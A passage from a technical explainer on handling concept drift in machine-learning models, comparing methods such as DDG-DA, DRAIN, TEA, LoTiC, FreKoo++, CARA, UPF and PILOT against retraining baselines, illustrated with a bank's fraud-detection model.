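For electricity, choosing a better model mattered more than forecasting drift. An ALSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, had an error of 0.1334 with plain rolling retraining, compared with 0.1622 for LightGBM with DDG-DA.

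The stock results are also less consistent than the headline figures. DDG-DA raised the ranking score for all seven models, but GRU's score rose only from 0.1182 to 0.1183. For three of the seven, the portfolio's largest fall from a peak was worse with DDG-DA than with exponential weighting, including the linear model, where it was 21.3% instead of 14.6%.

The solar data cover only 2014 to 2016, which is too short to test a yearly pattern. Shorter cycles are easier to learn from such data, and the weekly tasks provide many more examples of gradual change.

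#### Forecasting or better weighting

DDG-DA could beat the baselines without anticipating any change, just by learning which past data are generally useful for training. Data from a few months ago may be more useful than exponential weighting allows, or certain unusual periods may always be poor training data. One test would be to tune a fixed set of weights by age on the same past tasks, then see whether DDG-DA still does better.

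Li and colleagues cite two stock market examples as evidence that the weights respond to conditions. In one, the forecaster gave high weight to recent data and low weight to an earlier slump. In the other, at the start of the early 2016 crash, it gave more weight to past periods of falling prices. They attribute this to the method's forward-looking design. But the latest data already included the start of the crash, so the forecaster may have detected a condition that had already begun, much as MICE does.

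Li and colleagues also tested DDG-DA on unpredictable drift. They created four artificial datasets in which a linear rule generated the outcomes, and each change replaced that rule with a random new one. DDG-DA had no stable advantage over the other methods.

The lack of improvement on the random datasets is expected, because their old rules contain no information about the new one. It also makes the gains on real data stronger evidence of a usable pattern, since a method that improved results on every dataset might just be a better way to train models. It can't show whether the pattern is in how conditions change or in which past data are generally useful, because the random datasets contain neither.

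### What reweighting cannot produce

A weighted history contains only examples that have already occurred. If thieves invent a new tactic, no choice of weights can create an example of it. In the earlier case with slopes of 2 and 4, no set of weights can produce a slope of 5. If the slope rises by 1 every period, DDG-DA can at best put all its weight on the most recent period, so it will always be one period behind, like the latest-model baseline.

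A new mix of familiar examples is easier to handle. If foreign payments made up between 5% and 20% of past payments and will make up 30% next month, reweighting can match the new share by giving past foreign payments more weight. This works as long as the foreign payments themselves look the same as before.

The history a method can use also depends on how much past data it keeps. In 2020, a stock model with two years of data can't use the crash of early 2016, however similar the market becomes. An electricity model with one year of data can learn about this December only from last December. Keeping more data would provide more conditions to draw on, but it would take more storage, and the forecaster would have to exclude more irrelevant examples.

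Concentrating the weight also reduces the amount of data the model effectively learns from. A common measure is

effective number of examples = (Σqᵢ)² / Σqᵢ²,

where qᵢ is the weight of example i. If a bank has 100,000 payments and puts 90% of the weight on 10,000 of them, the effective number is about 12,300. The model may then make more errors from a shortage of data than it avoids by matching the next month better. This matters especially for fraud, since at a rate of one in 100, only about 123 of those effective payments would be fraudulent.

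DDG-DA also assumes that the pattern of drift stays the same, which Li and colleagues name as its main limitation. In the stock experiment, the forecaster kept the same parameters for all five test years. If thieves used to change tactics every three months and now do so every month, a forecaster trained on the old pace may keep giving weight to a tactic they have already dropped. Retraining the forecaster would help, but would first require several examples of the new pace.

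### Later approaches

Later methods address some of these problems, but their published results don't rank them directly against DDG-DA. MICE can return to an old condition without predicting when it will recur, and it limits the harm from a bad choice by mixing its prediction with one based on the latest rows. Wu and colleagues prove that MICE's accumulated loss never exceeds that of the latest-rows prediction by more than about 1.39, when each batch has a loss between 0 and 1 and older batches count for less. Since the sum covers roughly ten batches, this still allows an average excess of about 0.14 per batch, which could be serious. DDG-DA has no comparable guarantee, though a bank could similarly mix DDG-DA's forecasts with the latest-rows prediction.

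Like DDG-DA, MICE can only use examples it has stored. Zhao and Shen adjust the model's parameters directly, which can in principle give the model a slope that no past period had.

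## Forecasting the future model

A bank can also forecast the parameters of its next model. Suppose the best fraud model gives foreign payments a weight of 2.0 in January, 2.5 in February and 3.0 in March. If the bank expects this trend to continue, it can deploy a model with a weight of 3.5 for April before seeing any April payments. Reweighting past payments, as DDG-DA does, can't produce this value because no past month had it.

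Researchers call this problem temporal domain generalization, where a domain is the data from one period. A method receives labelled data from periods 1 to T, in order. θₜ denotes the parameters that suit period t, which are all the weights in a neural network. The method learns how the parameters changed from θ₁ to θ_T, then predicts the next ones without any future data, not even unlabelled inputs. Since no method can predict arbitrary change, this works only if the parameters change in a regular way.

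### When extrapolation beats the latest model

Even a perfectly regular path can be hard to extrapolate, because the bank never sees the true parameters. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes each fitted parameter as the true value plus noise from limited data and from events specific to one period.

In this invented example, a single parameter rises by v each period, and each estimate of it has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The bank's last two estimates are a, then b. The latest-model baseline uses b in the next period. On average, b is v below the parameter's new value, and it also has noise, so the baseline's mean squared error is v² + σ².

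Linear extrapolation predicts b + (b − a), or 2b − a. On average it gets the trend exactly right, but it doubles the noise in b and adds the noise in a, so its mean squared error is 4σ² + σ² = 5σ². This is lower than the error from using b unchanged, v² + σ², only if v is greater than 2σ.

The bank could also take only part of the step. If it uses b + s(b − a), the error is

(1 − s)²v² + (1 + 2s + 2s²)σ²,

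and the step that minimises this is

s = (v² − σ²) / (v² + 2σ²).

| Movement per period | Error of latest model | Error of full extrapolation | Best step | Error with best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ² | 5σ² | −0.50 | 0.50σ² |
| 0.5σ | 1.25σ² | 5σ² | −0.33 | 1.00σ² |
| σ | 2.00σ² | 5σ² | 0 | 2.00σ² |
| 2σ | 5.00σ² | 5σ² | 0.50 | 3.50σ² |
| 4σ | 17.00σ² | 5σ² | 0.83 | 4.50σ² |

The best step is always less than 1, even though the trend in this example never changes. When v is smaller than σ, the best step is negative, so the bank should move back towards the older estimate, because averaging out the noise helps more than following the trend.

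A longer history helps if the trend stays straight. Fitting a line through n estimates and extending it by one period gives an error of σ²(4n + 2) / (n(n − 1)). The error is 5σ² for two estimates, 1.1σ² for five and 0.47σ² for ten. With ten estimates, the line is more accurate than the latest model even when the parameter isn't moving.

None of this helps if the direction is random. If the parameter moves up or down by v with equal probability, extrapolating from two estimates has an error of 2v² + 5σ², which is always larger than the latest model's error of v² + σ².

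### Why neural networks are harder to extrapolate

Neural networks add another problem, because many different sets of weights can produce the same predictions. For example, a tiny network might output max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x), with weights of 1 and 5 in March and 5 and 1 in April. In both months, the output is 6x when x is positive and 0 when it is negative. Nothing has drifted, but extrapolating the weights gives 9 and −3 for May. The forecast output is then 9x for positive inputs and −3x for negative ones, which is wrong everywhere except at zero.

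*Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) demonstrates the effect with artificial data whose true parameters follow a smooth curve over time. Extrapolating the parameters of linear models fitted to each period worked well, but with small neural networks the extrapolated weights diverged and the predictions were much worse.

Starting each period's training from the previous period's weights reduces the problem, because training is then less likely to end at an equivalent but distant set of weights. Madaan and colleagues found that this kept successive models close together and improved every forecasting method they tried, but it doesn't guarantee that extrapolating from those models will produce a useful one.

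### DRAIN

DRAIN is an early method that forecasts a complete neural network. Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022), in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, train one network to produce the weights of another. They repeat these steps for each past period:

1. An encoder compresses the previous period's weights into a short list of numbers.
2. A recurrent network combines this list with its memory of earlier periods.
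3. A decoder turns the result into weights for the current period.
4. The training procedure measures how well these weights predict the period's outcomes, then adjusts the encoder, recurrent network and decoder to reduce the error.

The method produces the forecast by repeating the first three steps once more after the last labelled period. Bai and colleagues also add a multiple of the last few periods' weights to each new set of weights, to stop the method from forgetting earlier periods. Without this addition, the error on one artificial dataset rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.

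They compared DRAIN with three simple alternatives: training only on the last period, updating one model period by period, and training on all past periods together. The figures are percentages of wrong predictions for the first five datasets and mean absolute errors for the last two.

| Dataset | Last period only | Updated each period | All periods together | DRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating moons (artificial) | 14.9 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 3.2 |
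| Rotating digits (artificial) | 17.2 | 10.1 | 18.6 | 7.5 |
| Online news popularity | 36.0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Shuttle | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Electricity demand | 25.8 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 12.7 |
| House prices | 10.3 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Appliance energy use | 9.1 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 6.4 |

DRAIN beat all three alternatives on six of the seven datasets, though by very different margins. It cut the error on electricity demand almost in half, but on house prices it improved on the best simple alternative by only 4%.

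On news popularity, it did worse than all of them. Bai and colleagues attribute this to weak drift in that dataset. They also prove that, under their assumptions, DRAIN has a lower error than a model updated each period, which in turn has a lower error than a model trained on all periods together. The news results were in the reverse order, so at least one assumption must fail there. A bank therefore can't use the proof to predict whether DRAIN will help with its own data.

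The tests also cover only one future period for each dataset. Bai and colleagues ran each method ten times, which measures the randomness of training but not how well DRAIN would have forecast a different month.

Large networks are also difficult to forecast, because the decoder has to output every weight. Its parameter count grows in proportion to the number of weights times the width of its last hidden layer. If that layer is 100 units wide, forecasting a network of 66 million weights would take a decoder with about 6.6 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues suggest forecasting only the last few layers and sharing the rest across periods.

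### Forecasting a mixture of past models

Later methods reduce the number of quantities to forecast. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) introduces TEA, a method that forecasts how to mix existing models instead of predicting each weight. TEA starts with a base model trained on all past periods and fine-tunes it on one period at a time, from the newest to the oldest, with a penalty that keeps the weights from moving far. This produces one "expert" for each period.

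TEA then looks for the few directions in which the experts differ most and records each expert's position along them. A standard time series model extends these positions into the future. The final model is a weighted average of the experts, in which an expert at distance dᵢ from the predicted position gets a weight proportional to

(d_max − dᵢ)⁵,

where d_max is the largest distance. If four experts are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, their weights are about 88%, 12%, 0.4% and 0%.

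Averaging limits the damage from a bad forecast, since the result always lies between past models. But it also prevents TEA from following a trend beyond them. If the weight for foreign payments has risen from 2.0 to 3.0, TEA can't produce 3.5.

Liu and colleagues tested TEA on seven datasets of images and text. Its average accuracy over the future periods was 75.8%, compared with 74.1% for the newest expert and 74.6% for an equal average of all experts. TEA beat both on every dataset. The newest expert is a strong version of the latest-model baseline because it learned from all past periods before specialising in the last one.

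The order of the periods contains useful information. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the periods, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 60.9% on satellite images and from 96.0% to 95.5% on yearbook photographs. But as with DDG-DA, a fixed rule that favours newer data might do equally well.

They also tested DRAIN on data that arrive one period at a time, applying it to the whole network on two small datasets and to the last layer alone on five larger ones. DRAIN was more accurate than simple updating on only two of the seven datasets. TEA was more accurate than simple updating on all seven, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, but it kept 10% of the old training data to do so.

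### Forecasting a small core

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, forecast a small part of a large model. Their method, LoTiC, builds on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA leaves an existing weight matrix unchanged and adds a correction BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. LoTiC puts a small square matrix between them:

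correction at time t = B · F(t) · A.

B and A stay the same in every period, so only the core F(t) has to be forecast. In the main version, F(t) = exp(tM), where M is a matrix that the method learns from all past periods together. Each period multiplies the core by the same matrix, exp(M). This can describe steady growth, decay or rotation, but not a pattern that changes partway through.

In the experiments, each core has 64 entries. Applied to a language model with 8 billion parameters, LoTiC adds 6,144 trainable parameters to LoRA's 4.7 million, an increase of 0.13%. Koodos, an older method that forecasts the whole LoRA correction, needed 466 million trainable parameters for a model with 66 million parameters.

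Cai and colleagues compared LoTiC with eight alternatives on six datasets, using models with between 66 million and 8 billion parameters. LoTiC came first in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and model. The exception was sorting research papers by subject with the largest model, where LoTiC had an error of 42.6%, compared with 41.8% for updating a model each period.

Five of the 15 combinations use artificial rotation. In the rotating moons dataset, two crescent-shaped groups of points turn by 18° each period, and a model must tell the groups apart. The methods learned from 15 periods and were tested on the next five, when the points had turned 18° to 90° further than in the last training period. LoTiC's error was 0.6% to 2.4%, compared with 12.7% to 13.7% for a model trained on the last period only.

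This shows that LoTiC can find a simple rule and continue it, which Koodos failed to do beyond the first future period. However, a constant rotation is nearly ideal for a method that applies the same transformation every period. The bank has no reason to expect thieves to change their tactics by a constant amount each month.

LoTiC came first in nine of the ten remaining combinations, all of which use real data. Its gains were largest on yearbook photographs, where the task is to predict a student's gender. With the smaller image model, its error was 9.3%, compared with 11.7% for a model updated each period. On news headlines, the gains were usually below two percentage points.

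The result on photographs depends on the assumed pattern. When Cai and colleagues replaced the exponential core with a recurrent network, the error rose to 12.9%, worse than simple updating. A core that used time as a direct input gave 11.5%. They compared these versions on the future photographs, which doesn't show that someone in the last training year could have known which to choose.

### Separating trends from noise

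FreKoo++ addresses the noise in the earlier example. Yu and colleagues fit a network to each past period, then compress its weights into a short list of numbers. They describe the path of these numbers as a sum of patterns of the form

a · e^(gt) · cos(ωt + c),

where g is the rate of growth or decay and ω sets the speed of the cycle. If ω is zero, there is no cycle, only growth, decay or a constant level.

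The method treats slow, lasting patterns as predictable and fast or short-lived ones as noise. It learns how much of each pattern to put in each group, so it doesn't need a fixed boundary between them. To make a forecast, it extends the predictable part to the chosen date and holds the rest at its last observed value. This resembles taking a partial step in the invented example, except that the size of the step depends on the pattern.

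Growing patterns are dangerous over long horizons because a pattern that grows by 10% a period is almost ten times as large after 24 periods. Yu and colleagues therefore penalise growth during training. They prove that if no patterns grow, the error of the predictable part increases at most in proportion to the horizon. Removing the penalty raised the error on rotating moons from 1.3% to 2.5%.

FreKoo++ beat all three simple alternatives on each of 13 datasets, four of which use artificial rotation. On news popularity, where DRAIN had failed, its error was 31.1%, compared with 33.8% for a model trained on all periods together. On house prices, the error fell only from 9.7 to 9.3. An earlier version, FreKoo, did better than FreKoo++ on two of the seven datasets that both can handle.

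In some of these tests, beating the latest-model baseline means little because pooling data from all periods does much better. In one version of rotating moons, the points make about two and a half turns, and most of the angles in the test period have already appeared in training. Training on only the last period gave an error of 55.7%, while training on all periods together gave 13.5%. DRAIN's error was 53.2%, no better than guessing.

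For the seven datasets with evenly spaced periods, Yu and colleagues report exactly the same baseline figures as the DRAIN paper. Bai and colleagues had taken most of those figures from a 2021 paper by Nasery and colleagues. Reusing published results makes papers easier to compare, but these baselines don't reflect five years of improvements in training methods.

### Adjusting for drift during the label delay

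Proceed, Zhao and Shen's method for time series, adjusts for the drift that builds up while a model waits for its labels. It summarises the newest labelled example and the current inputs as two lists of numbers and subtracts one from the other. A small network turns the difference into factors that scale the model's parameters. Zhao and Shen also train this network on artificially varied drifts so that it learns more than the recent changes. On five real datasets with several forecasting models, Proceed reduced errors more than the other online learning methods they tested.

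Proceed has an advantage over the methods above because it uses the current inputs. It estimates drift that has already happened but doesn't show in the available labels yet. This suits time series, where the inputs are usually recent values of the quantity the model predicts, so a change in behaviour soon appears in them. A bank's fraud model would benefit less, because a new fraud tactic may barely change the inputs.

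Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, train a network in advance instead of fitting a path to each dataset. The training data are many artificial tables whose rules of cause and effect change over time. A user then supplies dated, labelled rows and a new case, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. Because the network learns about drift from the artificial tables, it could help a bank with too little history to learn a drift pattern from its own data. On 18 real and artificial datasets, its average accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest alternative. The method depends on real drift resembling the artificial kind, and it suits small and medium-sized tables.

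### A test without future data

Madaan and colleagues doubted that forecasts of parameters would work under realistic conditions. They point out that earlier researchers often used small models, didn't explain how they chose their settings, or used future data to choose them. Their own study covers six tasks.

| Data | Task | Model | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly news, 2012–2016 | Modelling text, and summarising articles | T5, with 70 or 770 million parameters | Next 12 months |
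| Yearbook photographs, 1930–2013 | Predicting gender | Small image network | Next 10 years |
| HuffPost headlines, 2012–2018 | Identifying the topic | DistilBERT | Next 3 years |
| Research paper titles, 2007–2022 | Identifying the subject | DistilBERT | Next 6 years |
| Satellite images, 2002–2017 | Classifying land use | DenseNet-121 | Next 6 years |

The last four datasets come from Wild-Time, a benchmark for drift in real data. In each period, Madaan and colleagues updated the previous model on new data. They then tried to improve it for the future using only the parameters of past models. One method averaged these parameters, another multiplied the latest ones by a number slightly below 1, and a third extrapolated:

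forecast = θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

Here α = 1 is a full step of linear extrapolation, like s = 1 in the invented example.

To choose α without future data, they found the value that would have best forecast the current period from earlier ones, then used it to forecast the next period. In March, for example, a bank could find the α that, applied to January and February, best fits March's data, then use it to forecast April. This method assumes that the best α changes little from one period to the next.

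No method consistently beat the latest model. These are the average accuracies on Wild-Time:

| Method | Photographs | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Latest model, shrunk | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Average of past models | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Linear extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |

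Extrapolation also failed on the news tasks. Madaan and colleagues measured performance on these tasks with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual text. In a test on summaries over two future years, the latest model had an average perplexity of 7.58, while the extrapolated model had 9.27. They also tried learning a single typical change from all past months, and scaling it according to how far ahead they were forecasting. Neither version beat the latest model.

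Shrinking the parameters helped slightly on the news tasks. In the second future year, it lowered perplexity by about 1%, from 7.66 to 7.59. By comparison, a model never updated after January 2012 eventually had a perplexity about 30% higher than one updated every month.

Madaan and colleagues suggest that shrinking a model's parameters makes it less overconfident about an uncertain future. However, they also found that the parameters grew steadily when each month's training continued from the last, but not when it started afresh. Shrinking may therefore correct a side effect of repeated updating without anticipating drift. They also used one factor for all months (about 0.957 for the smaller T5), so the result doesn't show that a user could have found the right factor in the first month.

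To find out why extrapolation failed, they chose α again for the summarisation task, this time using future validation data. The best value fluctuated from month to month and was often below 1 or negative. By the formula in the invented example, a best step below 1 is normal even when drift is perfectly steady, so it doesn't show that the trend is useless. The negative values are stronger evidence that it is, because the formula gives them when the movement between months is smaller than the noise. The fluctuation is a separate problem, because a step that worked last month may be wrong for the next.

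### Why the studies disagree

Madaan and colleagues' study and the studies on TEA and LoTiC all use three of the datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each study replaced its latest model with a forecast model. For TEA, the latest model is the newest expert, and for LoTiC it is the model updated each period. The LoTiC figures are for the smallest model tested on each dataset.

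| Forecast | Photographs | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation, Madaan and colleagues | −10.8 | −4.3 | −6.6 |
| TEA, Liu and colleagues | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| LoTiC, Cai and colleagues | +2.4 | +0.7 | +5.1 |

The 5.1-point gain on paper titles overstates LoTiC's advantage because the updated model was unusually weak on this data. A model trained on all periods together had an error of 54.1%, only 2.3 points above LoTiC's 51.8%.

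The results don't directly contradict each other, because the methods differ. Linear extrapolation relies on the difference between two noisy models. TEA stays within the range of past models, and LoTiC fits one simple rule to many periods. In the invented example, averaging and fitting a longer history both reduce the error for the same reason.

TEA and LoTiC also use more information than the methods of Madaan and colleagues, which had no access to old training data when producing a forecast. TEA returns to data from every period to train its experts, and LoTiC learns B, A and M from all periods together. Some of the gain may come from making better use of old data rather than from forecasting. Researchers could separate the two effects by holding LoTiC's core at its value for the last training period and measuring how much accuracy falls.

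Madaan and colleagues didn't test methods as flexible as DRAIN. They ruled out nonlinear predictors of parameters as impractical for large models, partly because the computation grows with the number of parameters and partly because there are too few past periods to learn a complicated path. LoTiC largely solves the computation problem, since it runs on a model ten times larger than any in their study, but the shortage of data remains. With only four training years in the headlines data, many different curves would fit the past equally well but give different forecasts.

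Their study is also stronger because, on the news data, they repeated the forecast from dozens of starting months, while the papers on DRAIN, TEA, LoTiC and FreKoo++ divide each dataset into past and future at a single date. A method can look good after one such date because the trend happened to continue. Cai and colleagues repeated each experiment three times but, as with DRAIN, tested every repetition on the same future data.

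Cai and colleagues chose LoTiC's settings using validation data from the training years, so they didn't tune it on future data. This is fair, but it favours settings that fit the past, which may not forecast best. The step-back rule in Madaan and colleagues' study is closer to what an organisation needs. Liu and colleagues used the same time series model, weighting formula and number of directions for the photographs, headlines, paper titles and rotating digits, which left less room to adjust TEA's forecast to each test.

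Artificial rotation doesn't explain all the positive results. Without it, DRAIN still beats the simple alternatives on four of five datasets, and FreKoo++ does so on all nine. But most of these tests measure how long a model can go without retraining. Cai and colleagues trained on photographs up to 1969 and tested on those up to 2013, a gap that no organisation would leave in practice. A bank that retrains every month needs only the next few months' parameters, and the latest model has less time to go out of date over that period. TEA's results for the first future period come closest to this situation. When data arrived one period at a time, TEA was more accurate than simple updating on all seven datasets, by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

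## Forecasting a model's error and deciding when to retrain

A bank that only wants to know when to retrain can forecast its model's error, which is a single number for each month, and may not need to forecast next month's payments or the weights of next month's model. The model's errors are also what cost the bank money. This method works for any type of model, but when the bank retrains, the new model still has to learn from the labelled payments available at the time.

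### Why a rising error is not enough

Retraining is worthwhile only if the new model would avoid enough mistakes to cover its cost. A forecast that the old model's error will rise doesn't establish this. In this invented example, the bank has a model from January and could train a new one in April:

| Model | Error in April | Error in May | Error in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in January | 5% | 6% | 8% |
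| Trained in April | 4% | 5% | 7% |

The January model's error rises by three points, but so does the April model's. Retraining saves only one point a month, because the increase comes from payments becoming harder for any model to classify. About half of the drops in accuracy in Ji and colleagues' insurance records involved the same problem.

A fault in the data feed can also raise a model's error. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that retraining in that case fits the model to corrupted inputs, so the new model may be worse than the old one.

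Even a perfect warning of drift can come too early for retraining to help. If thieves adopt a new tactic on 10 May and a bank retrains its fraud-detection model on 9 May, the training data will contain no examples of the tactic. Error forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding when to retrain if drift is gradual, because recent labelled data already reflect part of the change.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* suggests a check that takes little compute: regularly fit a small "shadow" model to recent data and compare it with the deployed model. If the shadow model does much better, retraining will probably help. If both do badly, the problem may lie in the inputs, the labels or the data pipeline.

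### CARA: weighing staleness against cost

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) introduces CARA, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm. In the paper's example, an estate agency predicts house prices. If its customers ask only about mansions, a change in the price of studio flats doesn't justify retraining.

CARA therefore gives more weight to errors on cases that resemble current requests. For a request q, labelled data D and a model M, it estimates the loss as

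ψ(q, D, M) = (1/|D|) · Σ sim(q, x) · ℓ(M, x, y),

where sim(q, x) is close to 1 for similar cases and close to 0 for very different ones, and ℓ is the model's loss on a labelled case. Adding this up over all current requests Q gives Ψ(Q, D, M). The cost of keeping an old model, which Mahadevan and Mathioudakis call its staleness cost, is

Ψ(Q, D_now, M_old) − Ψ(Q, D_old, M_old),

where D_old is the data from the time of training.

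The subtraction prevents some pointless retraining. Suppose customers start asking about houses that are hard to price, but the relationship between houses and prices hasn't changed. The model makes more mistakes, but both terms rise by about the same amount, so the staleness cost stays near zero.

This calculation assumes that a new model would do as well on today's data as the old model did on its own training data. If outcomes have become harder for any model to predict, CARA counts the extra difficulty as staleness. A model that has memorised its training data will also look stale on new data, even without drift.

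CARA has three versions. One retrains when the staleness cost exceeds a threshold, another when the total staleness cost since the last retraining exceeds a threshold, and the third at a fixed interval. Each version uses past data to find the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest cost. CARA relies on that setting continuing to work and doesn't forecast individual errors.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared CARA with an "oracle", the lowest-cost schedule someone could choose if they knew all the later data. On three real datasets, the threshold version's cost was 8% above the oracle's for electricity prices, 6% above for flight delays and 26% above for forest types. They also tested ADWIN, which detects drift by comparing the average error on older and newer data. Retraining after every ADWIN alarm led to costs 286%, 86% and 74% above the oracle's on the same datasets, respectively.

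These figures favour CARA because they use its own estimate of staleness, not the number of actual mistakes. Retraining after ADWIN alarms gave higher accuracy on electricity prices (72%, compared with 68% for CARA) and forest types (80%, compared with 66%), but CARA retrained much less often, about 2 times instead of 20 for electricity and 17 times instead of 43 for forest types.

A simpler rule did almost as well as CARA on the three real datasets. It retrains whenever the current staleness cost exceeds the retraining cost, so it doesn't need to search for a threshold. Its cost relative to the oracle was within three percentage points of CARA's on each real dataset, but it did much worse on some artificial data.

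### UPF: forecasting the whole table of errors

Regol and colleagues try to forecast the missing entries in a table like the bank's. Their method is called UPF, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster. As before, eᵢⱼ is the expected loss at time j of a model trained at time i. The total cost to minimise is

C = α × (number of retrainings) + Σ e_r(t),t,

where the sum runs over all periods t, and r(t) is the time of the latest retraining. The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. At α = 0.02, one retraining costs as much as two percentage points of extra error for one period.

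In the bank's example, keeping the January model gives a total of 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.19. Retraining in April at α = 0.02 gives a lower total, 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.18, so it is worthwhile. At α = 0.04, the total with retraining would be 0.20, and the bank should keep the old model.

UPF makes its decision in four steps:

1. It fits a linear regression to the known entries. The inputs are i, j, the model's age j − i and a measure of how much the average inputs changed between the two newest datasets.
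2. It turns each predicted error into a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1.
3. It adds up the uncertain costs of the remaining periods, once assuming that the bank retrains now and once assuming that it doesn't. Both totals assume that later decisions follow the same rule.
4. It recommends retraining if the 95th percentile of the total cost is lower with retraining than without.

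If the regression predicts an error of μ with variance σ², the two parameters of the Beta distribution are μk and (1 − μ)k, where k = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1. For a predicted error of 30% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, k is 83 and the parameters are 24.9 and 58.1. UPF refits the regression as new results arrive.

The 95th percentile is meant to protect against unreliable forecasts. It gave lower costs than the median on five of six datasets, by at most about 4%. The reason for this gain is unclear, because UPF gives all its error forecasts the same variance and treats them as independent. The totals with and without retraining therefore have the same spread, so moving from the median to the 95th percentile should raise both by nearly the same amount and rarely change the decision.

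#### Results

Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real and two artificial datasets. In the main tests, each method learned from seven past periods, which provided 21 known errors, then decided whether to retrain in each of eight more. The researchers averaged the cost over a range of α, from the value that makes retraining free to the value at which the oracle never retrains.

UPF had the lowest average cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. UPF's cost was lower than the next best method's by 18% on wildlife photographs, 8% on one artificial dataset and 5% on electricity prices. On the other three datasets where UPF led, the difference was less than 0.5%. With four past periods instead of seven, UPF came first on five of six datasets.

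For electricity prices, Regol and colleagues give details at two values of α:

| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| ADWIN, sensitive setting | 1.2 | 3.32 | 1.2 | 2.39 |
| CARA, fixed interval | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| CARA, threshold | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |

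At α = 0.9, UPF almost matched the oracle, but the best policy was never to retrain, which needs no forecast. CARA's threshold version also never retrained, yet its cost was 2.78. Two policies that never retrain should have the same cost on the same data, so the 0.10 gap between them, ten times the gap between UPF and the oracle, probably comes from differences between test runs.

The test is harder when the retraining cost is low, because the timing of retraining matters. At α = 0.1, UPF achieved about 59% of the oracle's saving over never retraining, but it retrained less than half as often. Regol and colleagues don't include the obvious alternative of retraining every period. If that policy had matched the oracle's 83% accuracy, its total cost would have been 8 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.17 = 2.16, slightly less than UPF's.

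The tests also make retraining look more useful than it would be when labels arrive late. The researchers retrain a model on labelled data from one period, then score it on other cases from the same period. A bank that waits a month for labels would have to retrain on data at least a month old.

On some datasets, UPF doesn't need very accurate forecasts. When Regol and colleagues deliberately used a worse forecaster, the cost rose by 3% on flight delays and 2% on electricity prices, but by 9% on an artificial dataset in which the labelling rule changed. On game reviews, when the cost of retraining was low, UPF retrained about as often as the oracle but at the wrong times, and it did worse than methods that retrained more often.

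An organisation can sometimes rule out retraining without a detailed forecast. Let L be the most that a model's error can change when its training data are one period newer. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule over T periods has at most

T − √(α/L)

retrainings. With T = 8 and L = 0.01, this falls below 1 when α exceeds 0.49, so the organisation should never retrain. The bound can be loose. On one artificial dataset, it ruled out retraining only above α = 0.96, although the oracle had already stopped at about 0.5. In practice, the organisation also has to estimate L from past data.

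### PILOT: learning from later rises in error

*Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, by Kwak, Jung and Park, introduces PILOT, a method for deciding when to retrain models that forecast the next 96 values of a time series.

To train PILOT, the researchers run an unchanged model over past data and calculate, for each time,

g = (average squared error over the next 48 hours) − (average squared error over the last 48 hours).

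g is called a "pseudo-label" because it shows whether the error rose, not whether retraining would have helped. Producing it takes little compute because it doesn't require training extra models. A small neural network, the scorer, then learns to predict g from 24 recent records of the model's error. Each record contains the latest error in several forms and its average over the previous 20 steps.

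In use, PILOT triggers retraining when the score is more than one standard deviation above its running average, then waits at least 100 hours before triggering again. The rule doesn't account for the cost of retraining. It is also likely to trigger retraining even when retraining never helps, because almost any series of scores includes some that are well above average.

Kwak and colleagues tested PILOT on eight datasets with three forecasting models, or backbones: DLinear, iTransformer and TimesNet. The table gives each policy's average rank by forecasting error, where 1 is best and 7 is worst. KSWIN is a drift detector that compares the distribution of recent errors with that of earlier errors.

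| Policy | Rank, DLinear | Rank, iTransformer | Rank, TimesNet | Trigger precision | Episode hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.92 | 0.707 | 0.468 |
| Periodic | 2.73 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 0.482 | 0.417 |
| ADWIN | 4.13 | 3.21 | 3.71 | 0.518 | 0.243 |
| KSWIN | 3.81 | 5.13 | 3.58 | 0.514 | 0.574 |
| UPF | 4.15 | 4.92 | 3.73 | 0.437 | 0.353 |
| CARA | 4.85 | 4.73 | 4.90 | 0.588 | 0.233 |
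| No retraining | 6.33 | 4.35 | 6.17 | – | – |

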